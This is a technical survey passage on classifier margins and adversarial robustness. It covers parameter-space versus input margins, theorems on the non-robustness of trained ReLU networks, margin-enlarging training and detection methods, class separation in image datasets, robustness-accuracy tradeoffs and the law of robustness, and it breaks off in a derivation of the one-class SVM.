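Maximizing a deep network's margin in parameter space looks just like training a hard-margin support vector machine, with $\|\theta\|$ in place of $\|w\|$. In a linear classifier, $\|w\|$ is the slope of the score, so making it small pushes the boundary away from the examples. But $\|\theta\|$ is the combined size of the weights in every layer, which is not the slope of the network's score at any input. The margin in parameter space is the output margin relative to the size of the weights, so it can be large even when the input margins are small.

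The training method also affects which margin grows. *Watch Your Step* (2026) recounts that, for linear models, the norm that defines the method's steps replaces the $\ell_2$ norm. Sign gradient descent moves every weight by the same amount, so it keeps the largest weight small. By the dual-norm formula, this maximises the $\ell_1$ input margin. For Adam, the usual method for deep networks, which margin grows depends on the step-size schedule and can also depend on how training batches the examples, according to earlier work cited in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026).

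### A large margin in the weights and a small one in the inputs

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the two kinds of margin can conflict. Their simplest case, with 10,000 readings per example, has 10,000 training examples, half in each class. Each example has a single reading of 100, in a different position from every other example's, and all its other readings are 0. The case compares two networks, each with one ReLU unit per example, and each unit's output counts for its example's class.

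In the first network, a unit computes 0.02 times its own reading, minus 1. It outputs 1 for its own example, and for any other example its input is $-1$, so it is off. In the second network, a unit computes 0.01 times its own reading, with no constant. It also outputs 1 for its own example, but for any other example its input is 0, so any increase turns it on.

| | First network | Second network |
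|---|---|---|
| Score of every training example, towards its own class | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights and constants, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| $\ell_2$ change needed to reach the boundary | at least 50 | 1.41 |

An attacker can bring an example to the second network's boundary by adding 0.02 to each of the 5,000 readings that belong to the other class. Each of the 5,000 units then subtracts 0.0002 from the score of 1, and together they reduce it to 0. In the first network, constants and larger weights keep these units inactive, which makes the network robust. These constants and weights add nothing to the training scores, so the second network, which omits the constants and uses smaller weights, has the larger margin in parameter space.

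The general theorem is about two-layer ReLU networks of any width, trained on $m$ examples of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The examples must be nearly perpendicular to one another. If $p$ is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them, the theorem requires

$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}.$$

If the smaller class makes up a share $c$ of the examples, then at every KKT point a single change $z$, with length of order $\sqrt{d/m}/c$, alters the decision on every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Yet there is a two-layer network with at least $m$ units that classifies all the examples correctly and tolerates changes of order $\sqrt{d}$. When $m$ is proportional to $d$ and the dot products stay bounded, a change of fixed length is enough to make the trained network fail, however large $d$ becomes.

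The proof starts from the KKT conditions, under which each unit's weight vector is a weighted sum of training examples. For positive units, which push the output toward the positive class, this sum adds positive examples and subtracts negative ones. For negative units, the signs are reversed. The change $z$ is a multiple of the sum of all the positive examples minus all the negative ones. Since the examples are nearly perpendicular, the terms in these sums cannot cancel. Subtracting $z$ from a positive example therefore lowers the input to every positive unit and raises the input to every negative unit.

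Some negative units may be off at first, but the conditions also imply that their inputs are not far below zero, so a small part of the change turns them on. The combined negative units must be strong enough to give every negative example a score of $-1$, so their total output then rises quickly. Every training example has a score of exactly $1$ or $-1$, so a fall of 2 is enough to reverse the score of a positive example.

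The condition on $m$ is severe. With 10,000 input dimensions, it allows 3,333 perpendicular examples but only about a dozen random ones. With a dozen examples, $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 29, which is not small compared with an input of length 100. Vardi and colleagues therefore also trained networks on randomly generated examples with random labels, using up to 1,000 input dimensions and $d^{1.5}$ examples (about 31,600). A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$ still changed the decision on every example at or close to the smallest margin, and at least 92% of the examples in these larger datasets were that close. Varying the network width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

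These experiments extend the result well beyond what the theorem covers, with two reservations. The largest datasets had more examples than the network had units, so for them the existence theorem does not guarantee a robust network of the same size. The networks were also trained with growing step sizes until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, to get close to a KKT point. Training in practice stops much earlier, so the theorem describes a point that practical training approaches but does not reach.

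### Clustered data and a different activation

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the theorem from training examples to new inputs, which are what a safety engineer cares about. The inputs come from $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of the two classes, and the cluster centres have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. The training set needs only about $k\ln^2 d$ examples, but can be much larger than $d$. Every KKT point then classifies new inputs accurately, but if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a single change of length on the order of $\sqrt{d/k}$ reverses almost all of those decisions. A network with one unit per cluster could tolerate changes of length $\sqrt{d}/8$.

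The reason is much the same as before. Near an input from one cluster, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of that cluster's centre, whereas the trained network responds to changes in all $k$ directions, so an attacker can use all of them at once. The data contain enough information for robust classification. When the clusters are tight, giving each new input the class of its nearest training example would be accurate and would withstand changes of the order of $\sqrt{d}$.

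It is unclear how far this result applies to real data. With ten exactly perpendicular clusters, the assumptions require about 3,400 inputs if the noise around each centre has a total length of about 1, and about 50 million if the noise in every reading has a standard deviation of 1. Classes of photographs also do not form perpendicular clusters. The result is best read as a counterexample to the claim that gradient training produces robust networks whenever the data allow them.

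Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replied that the ReLU is part of the cause. They scale the data so that the centres of the $k$ clusters have length 1, and compare two classifiers that a two-layer network can represent. In the first, each unit points towards the average of a whole class, and a change only slightly longer than $1/\sqrt{k}$ can cause a misclassification. In the second, each unit points towards a single cluster, and the classifier tolerates changes of almost $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ if its activation is a suitable power of the ReLU. With 100 clusters, these limits are about 0.1 and 0.71. No accurate classifier can tolerate larger changes than the second, because the cluster centres are $\sqrt{2}$ apart.

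To steer training towards the second kind, they replace the ReLU with

$$\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input $x$ of length 1, this activation equals the ordinary ReLU output times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $x$ and the weight vector $w$. A unit that points towards the average of 50 perpendicular centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them, so with $p = 3$ its output shrinks to 2% of the ReLU value. A unit that points at one centre keeps its full response to that cluster, and training now favours units of this kind.

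In 2024, researchers had only conjectured that training finds these classifiers. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved it for $p > 2$, given exactly perpendicular centres, tight clusters with equal numbers of training examples, and small initial weights. They used the squared loss, to which Lyu and Li's theorem does not apply, so they do not attribute the robustness to a large margin in parameter space. In a test with 20 clusters, a network with the new activation came close to the best possible robustness. A two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with the smoother tanh activation and logistic regression were all much less robust.

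Their 2024 paper also tested the activation on MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose with $p$, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher than with the ReLU. However, the units did not learn the individual digits, so the improvement must have a different cause from the one in the theory.

Even when training converges to the largest input margin, it may take far too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at $-1$ and $1$. Gradient descent converges to the best boundary, which is at 0, but the boundary's position after $t$ steps is roughly proportional to $1/\ln t$, with a constant that depends on the initial weights and is almost never zero. Halving the remaining error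 therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, though their proof covers only this network.

### Training for a larger input margin

Ordinary training does not reliably enlarge input margins, so several methods target them directly. Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku et al., 2018) builds the multi-class certificate into the loss. It chooses a target radius $c$, computes a bound $L$ from the current weights, and adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. With $c = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, each wrong class gains 1.41. Training can offset this by widening the score gaps or reducing $L$, but not by scaling up all the scores, because the added term grows with them.

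The per-point robust support vector machine uses the same idea, putting $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ inside the loss. For a linear classifier $\|w\|_*$ is exact, but the bound for a network is usually too large. Training then has to satisfy a stricter requirement than the target radius needs, which can reduce accuracy. Later designs such as SortNet avoid the loose product by building the network to have a known Lipschitz constant of 1, but this restricts what the network can compute.

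Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, by Ding and colleagues, pushes the decision boundary away from correctly classified training examples. For each of these examples, an attack searches for the smallest change that alters the decision, and training lowers the loss at the point the attack reaches. Misclassified examples receive ordinary training until the network classifies them correctly. Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation budget for every example, which may be much larger than one example's margin and much smaller than another's. In MMA training, each example's budget is its current margin, up to a set maximum. The method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant, but it gives no robustness certificate.

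Khan and colleagues combined a Lipschitz penalty with a prototype classifier, which stores one typical image per class and assigns each new input to the class of the nearest prototype. A network maps the images to short lists of features, and the classifier measures distances between these lists. Moving an input's features by $r$ adds at most $r$ to their distance from the correct prototype and takes at most $r$ from their distance to any wrong one. The decision therefore cannot change within a radius of half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the correct one. If those distances are 3 and 1, the radius is 1. If the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, dividing the radius by $L$ gives a certified radius for the image.

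To keep $L$ small, training adds noise to each image and penalises the network if the features move more than 0.032 times as far as the image. The table shows the results for the prototype classifier. The last two columns give the average $\ell_2$ change an attack needed to alter the decision. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, Lipschitz training | Change needed, standard | Change needed, Lipschitz |
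|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 | 0.414 |

The method clearly works on MNIST, where the Lipschitz-trained prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.20, while every network trained without the Lipschitz penalty fell close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered accuracy and did not increase the size of the $\ell_2$ change. The gain on Imagenette was within one standard deviation.

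None of this robustness is certified, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, because the penalty is computed only on random changes. On MNIST, the features moved on average 0.028 times as far as the image, just within the limit. But an attacker looks for the direction that moves the features most. For a linear map from 784 numbers to 16 features, the worst direction stretches at least seven times as much as a typical random one, which would put the true constant at about 0.2 or more. On CIFAR-10, even random changes exceeded the limit 95% of the time.

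They also report that their early experiments mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase. This misdirected the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

### Refusing inputs that lie close to the boundary

An operator who cannot retrain a network can still refuse the inputs on which its decision is fragile, and pass them to a person or a safe fallback. The method of Zhang and colleagues, published in October 2026, does this. Suppose an attacker changes an input $x$ by at most $\epsilon$, and the decision goes from class A to class B. Before the change, A led B by at least $q(x)$. Afterwards, B leads A by at least $q(\hat{x})$, where $\hat{x}$ is the altered input. The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least $q(x) + q(\hat{x})$, and it cannot have changed by more than $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$,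 so

$$q(\hat{x}) \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon - q(x).$$

The operator does not know $q(x)$, but $q(x)$ is never negative, so refusing every input with a gap of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack within the budget, whatever the attack method. With $L = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.3$, the threshold is about 0.42.

The rule also refuses many unaltered inputs, because their gaps are small too. On SortNet, it refused 10.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues compare this with refusing every image whose certified radius, as computed for SortNet, is below the budget, which gave 22%, 59% and 86%. With the same value of $L$, however, the two rules are identical, since a gap below $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ means a certified radius below $\epsilon$. The lower figures therefore presumably come from a different bound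 on how fast the scores can change, and the guarantee depends on that bound being valid.

For ordinary networks, where no useful $L$ is available, the method estimates one for each incoming input $z$. It runs a ten-step attack on $z$ within the budget, which ends at some point $z'$. Let $q(z')$ now stand for the lead that the class chosen at $z$ still has at $z'$, which is negative if the attack has changed the decision. The estimate is

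$$L' = \frac{q(z) - q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon},$$

and the simpler of two versions of the detector refuses $z$ if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}L'\epsilon$. Substituting $L'$ turns the right-hand side into $q(z) - q(z')$, so the condition reduces to $q(z') \le 0$. The detector thus attacks every input itself and refuses those on which the attack succeeds.

This rule is sensible because an input that an attacker has altered lies within $\epsilon$ of an original with a different class. A change that alters the decision must therefore exist, and the detector misses it only if its search fails. In tests on a standard CIFAR-10 network (VGG16), the detector caught every successful attack, but it also refused 15% of unaltered images at a budget of 0.05, 30% at 0.1, 75% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.5.

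Zhang and colleagues count 76% of the attacks at a budget of 0.1 as both caught and certified. Certification requires $L'$ to be at least as large as a value that depends on the unaltered original. An experimenter can check this, but an operator can't because they don't have the original. The certificate also applies only to attacks that the detector refuses, and only a valid global $L$ gives assurance about an input that the detector accepts.

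They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and maximizes the wrong class's lead. None of these attacks got past the detector on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A different attacker might look for misclassified inputs with scores so flat around them that the detector's short search finds no direction to follow.

The detector raises a false alarm when an attack on an unaltered image succeeds, so its false alarms also show how many decisions are fragile. The table lists them alongside the certificates for CIFAR-10 at three $\ell_2$ radii. CRM is a training method that enlarges margins while limiting the Lipschitz constant.

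| Share of unaltered images whose decision | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is certified, SortNet | 78% | 41% | 14% |
| withstood the ten-step attack, SortNet | 91% | 79% | 65% |
| is certified, CRM | 75% | 32% | 4% |
| withstood the ten-step attack, standard VGG16 | 70% | 25% | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues used SortNet and CRM as baselines, so these figures are not the best reported. They include stable decisions that are incorrect, so the certified and robust accuracies cannot exceed them. For SortNet at a radius of 0.5, the true share of stable decisions could be between 14% and 65%. A radius of 0.5 is small. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each number in the image by about 2.3 grey levels.

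Enlarging the margins reduces false alarms. After Zhang and colleagues trained VGG16 against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5, the second version of their detector refused 32% of unaltered images at that attack size, down from 94%, and still caught at least 99% of the attacks.

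## How large a margin the data allow

The safety argument holds only if the margin is larger than the attack budget and the correct answer stays the same throughout that budget. Both conditions depend on the data as well as the classifier. Suppose two inputs of different classes lie a distance $2r$ apart. A classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere on the line between them, so their margins add up to at most $2r$ and cannot both exceed $r$. If a healthy bearing can run at 70 degrees and a faulty one at 74, no classifier that gets both right can have a margin of more than 2 degrees at both readings.

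### Overlapping classes

The classes often overlap, which makes some error unavoidable. Suppose the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two means lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary, each at a distance of 2. This boundary gives the lowest possible error rate, 2.3%, which is the chance that an input falls more than two standard deviations towards the other class. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 can push any input within 1 of the boundary across it, which raises the error rate to 15.9%, and a budget of 2 raises it to 50%.

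A better classifier or a larger training set would not help. The attacker can move every input by 1 directly towards the other class, which leaves two normal distributions whose means are 1 from the boundary. Even the best classifier for those distributions errs on 15.9% of inputs. Robustness does not reduce clean accuracy here, because the same boundary is best with and without the attack.

### Arguments from high-dimensional geometry

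Some researchers have argued that small margins are unavoidable when the input consists of many numbers. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A boundary at radius 1.15 would classify every input correctly with a margin of 0.15. They trained a network on 50 million examples and found no errors among 20 million random test points. But when they attacked the network with a search confined to the inner sphere, they reached an error at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

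They proved that if a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions a cap that covers 1% of the sphere reaches to within about 0.10 of the equator. A cap that covers one ten-millionth reaches to within 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore little more than doubles the distance.

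The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and it assumes that the inputs cover the sphere evenly. Gilmer and colleagues tested how well the idea carries over to MNIST. They constructed a region that contains 1% of the images and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The network's error rate would have allowed a much larger distance, so the geometry does not explain why the errors were so close.

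Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that also covers perfect classifiers. Each of the numbers in an image lies between 0 and 1, so the possible images fill a cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of this cube. A random input from the class is either misclassified or within an $\ell_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of a different decision with probability at least

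$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class, with 1 meaning that it covers the cube evenly. (The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct to $\pi$.) With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$ the probability is 99.3%, however many numbers the image has. For a CIFAR-10 image, a change of length 1 can alter each number by less than five grey levels.

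Suppose, for example, that a classifier checks whether the average of all the numbers in an image is above one half. A completely random image is typically about 0.29 from that boundary, whether it has ten numbers or a million, while the diagonal of the cube grows from 3.2 to 1,000.

The theorem's weak point is $U$, which can be very large because real images are not spread evenly through the cube. If each pixel value in a class stays within half of its range, $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$ for CIFAR-10-sized images. The theorem then gives no information about changes shorter than about 26, which is nearly half the cube's diagonal.

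Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube real classes occupy, expressing the volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$ for images with $n$ numbers. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. The estimates are rough because they rely on rotated, cropped and filtered copies of a few hundred photographs per class. Even so, with $\lambda = 0.80$ the theorem applies only to attacks whose mean squared change per number is above about 0.25, but real attacks typically needed 0.0001 or less.

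Resolution did matter in practice. The same researchers took the most robust of 16 networks at each resolution and measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, this fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated images. The margin measured as the total $\ell_2$ length of the change still grew, from about 2.0 to 5.2 for the food photographs, because the larger images have 39 times as many numbers.

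Shafahi and colleagues found that high resolution alone need not have this effect. If every pixel of an MNIST image becomes a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels, the best achievable $\ell_2$ margins grow by a factor of exactly $b$, so the change per pixel stays the same. Ordinary training still produced networks that were easier to fool on the enlarged images. After adversarial training, the margins grew as predicted, so ordinary training had caused the extra vulnerability. CIFAR-10 images contain about as many values as MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56, but under either kind of training, networks for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of images within each class.

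### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the class separation directly. For each training image, they found the nearest training image of a different class in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The table gives the smallest of these distances and half of it, which is the largest margin that both images in the closest pair can have.

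| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The ceiling is above the budget in every row. MNIST studies often use a budget of 0.3, which is also below the MNIST ceiling.

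Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart. It considers every example that could occur in any class and assigns each input to the class of the nearest one. A change shorter than $r$ leaves an input less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the input is still classified correctly.

This rule requires knowing every possible member of each class. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that giving a point the class of its nearest training example, which avoids this requirement, fails on the concentric spheres. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one. The nearest neighbour of nearly every outer point is therefore an inner point.

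Separation in a dataset is also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separate. If each input in the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions has 3,072 readings, two random inputs are about 78 apart, and even the closest pair from different classes among 10,000 examples is likely to be more than 70 apart. A classifier could probably fit those examples with a margin of 35, yet no classifier can have an error rate below 15.9% under a perturbation budget of 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets rather than the underlying distributions, and argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. But no close pairs appear in the normal example either, and its classes overlap. Yang and colleagues' measurements do show that a classifier can fit their training sets with margins above the usual budgets.

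### Accuracy against robustness

In the normal example, one boundary is best for both accuracy and robustness. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which the two conflict. Each input has one strong reading, either 1 or $-1$, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has many weak readings with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean is slightly above zero in the positive class and equally far below it in the negative class. With 10,000 weak readings and means of $\pm 0.03$, their average alone identifies the class with more than 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can change every reading by 0.06 can give the weak readings of one class the same distribution as those of the other.

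After this attack, a positive input whose strong reading is correct looks just like a negative input whose strong reading is wrong. Inputs with a wrong strong reading make up 5% of the total, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It must therefore get at least four fifths of the attacked inputs wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19%, even with unlimited training data. A classifier that uses only the strong reading has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

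Tsipras and colleagues also prove that a soft-margin support vector machine relies on the weak readings, which makes it fragile. If the means of the 10,000 weak readings are at least 0.04 from zero, it has more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under an attack of twice that size. This happens because the machine's margin is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, in which the weak readings together put the class means 4 from the boundary, while the strong reading contributes a distance of only 1. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm these distances are 0.04 and 1, so maximising the $\ell_\infty$ margin would tend to favour the strong reading.

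Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this problem overlap, unlike those in their image datasets, and that training methods cause the loss of accuracy seen in practice. The table gives some of their results on test images, at the same budgets as in the previous table.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.2% | 59.8% |
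| MNIST, adversarial | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet, standard | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 90.3% | 82.3% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises a model when its scores change near an example. Dropout switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. An attack of ten steps is fairly weak, so the figures in the last column may be too high.

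The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on 93% of its training images but only 44% of the test images, so its robustness generalised poorly. This gap and the gain from dropout both support Yang and colleagues. CIFAR-10 may still contain many weak cues like those in the constructed problem, which any robust classifier would have to give up.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study classifiers whose boundary can have any shape. For an attack budget $\epsilon$ in any norm, they prove that the best boundary under attack lies within a distance of order $\epsilon$ or $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate one, depending on how regular the latter is. A small budget therefore requires only a small shift of the boundary. The error rate under attack can still be high, as in the normal example,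 where the boundary does not move at all.

### Margins that are too large

A classifier's margin can also be larger than the true class allows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter the digit a person sees but leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Their program took a test image, found the closest training image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test image towards it within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. One of the researchers also edited images by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With a budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images and the hand edits on 88%.

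They tried these images on a network certified to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original answer on 96% of the program's images, as expected from the certificate, but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-edited images. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label stays right throughout the radius.

Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among images that people labelled differently after a perturbation within a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network trained against PGD attacks of that size agreed 0% of the time. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but networks trained against a range of budgets showed the same trend.

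The altered images also reduce the largest margin a classifier can have. The closest MNIST images of different digits are 0.737 apart, but Tramèr and colleagues produced recognisable digits of another class within 0.3 of real ones. If a classifier labels both images in such a pair correctly, its margin is at most 0.15 at one or both of them. MNIST contains only neatly centred digits, so the classes look further apart than they are.

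This also explains why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem. In MNIST, for instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it, but a person would not use it to recognize one. A classifier can rely on such cues and be accurate and very stable on the test set. When Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data, robust networks agreed with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary network.

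A better measure of distance would solve the problem, but it is as hard to find as a perfect classifier. If inputs of the same class were always closer together under that measure than inputs of different classes, copying the class of the nearest example would always give the right answer.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Even if the data allow a large margin, a classifier may have too few parameters to achieve it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with $p$ adjustable parameters that fit $n$ training examples with $d$ numbers each. The labels are partly random, and the function fits them more closely than it could by predicting only their non-random part, so it must have memorised some of the noise. If the inputs have a length of about 1, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

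$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as examples, $L$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, or 28 for images the size of MNIST's. Keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, $d$ times as many as the fit alone.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means any function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is almost constant on most inputs. The probability that such a function differs noticeably from its average at a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit random labels, the function must differ this much at a fixed fraction of the $n$ examples, which has probability about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ appreciably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

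The law depends on the noise. If a wide gap separates two classes and a flat boundary fits in it, a linear classifier with $d + 1$ parameters has a large margin on any number of examples. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before the network starts to fit noise could avoid the law. The law also depends on its assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that on the order of $n$ parameters may be enough for general distributions. However, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for less strongly concentrated inputs, several outputs and dependent training examples.

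Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images. If these effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, the law implies that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of 2021 had.

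A large Lipschitz constant need not mean a small input margin, since the score may be steep only far from the inputs. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore state a law for the margin itself. It covers classifiers that output only a class, and so jump at the boundary. Their measure, class stability, is the average input margin over the distribution of inputs. They take a finite family of classifiers, let $p$ be the logarithm of its size, and assume isoperimetry, at least as many parameters as examples, and a minimum error rate that no member of the family can beat on new inputs. With high probability, every member that does clearly better than this minimum on the training set has a class stability of at most the order of

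$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}$$

when $d$ is large. With $p$ close to $n$, the average margin is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a margin that does not shrink as $d$ grows again needs about $nd$ parameters.

Extending this to networks with continuous weights is harder, because a tiny change to a weight can reverse every decision. For example, changing $w$ from 0.001 to $-0.001$ reverses every decision based on the sign of the score $w\tanh(x)$. Von Berg and colleagues avoid this problem by using the certified radius instead of the input margin. Their theorem therefore limits only the average certified radius for these networks, and the average input margin could be larger.

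They tested the prediction on networks of different widths, all trained to at least 99% accuracy on the training set. The average change an attack needed grew with width and then levelled off, both in CIFAR-10 networks and in MNIST networks whose units jump between two values. These results agree with the direction of the law but do not test the rate of $nd$. Extra width also does not guarantee larger margins, since it made almost no difference in Vardi and colleagues' experiments on random data.

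## How one-class support vector methods enclose normal operation

When no examples of failure are available for training, one-class support vector methods fit a region, called the normal operating envelope, around the normal data and treat every input outside it as abnormal. Their training also maximises a margin, but this margin does not measure the distance from any failure.

### Separating normal data from the origin

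In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) kept the machinery of the two-class method by letting a single point, the origin of feature space, stand in for everything abnormal. Their one-class SVM maps each training input $x_i$ to its image $\phi(x_i)$ and looks for a hyperplane $w \cdot \phi(x) = \rho$ that has the images on one side and the origin on the other. The origin lies at a distance $\rho/\|w\|$ from this hyperplane. To make that distance large while letting some training points fall short, training solves

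$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to } w \cdot \phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training points, $\xi_i$ is the slack of point $i$, and $\nu$ (nu), a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty on slack. A smaller $\nu$ makes the penalty larger.

The solution follows from attaching a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ to each constraint on a score and $\beta_i \ge 0$ to each constraint on a slack. This gives the Lagrangian

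$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i - \sum_i \alpha_i\bigl(w \cdot \phi(x_i) - \rho + \xi_i\bigr) - \sum_i \beta_i\xi_i.$$

Setting its derivatives with respect to $w$, $\rho$ and each $\xi_i$ to zero yields

$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i\phi(x_i), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\nu n} - \beta_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}.$$

So $w$ is a weighted average of the images, and no image may have a weight above $1/(\nu n)$. Substituting these conditions back leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, the dual:

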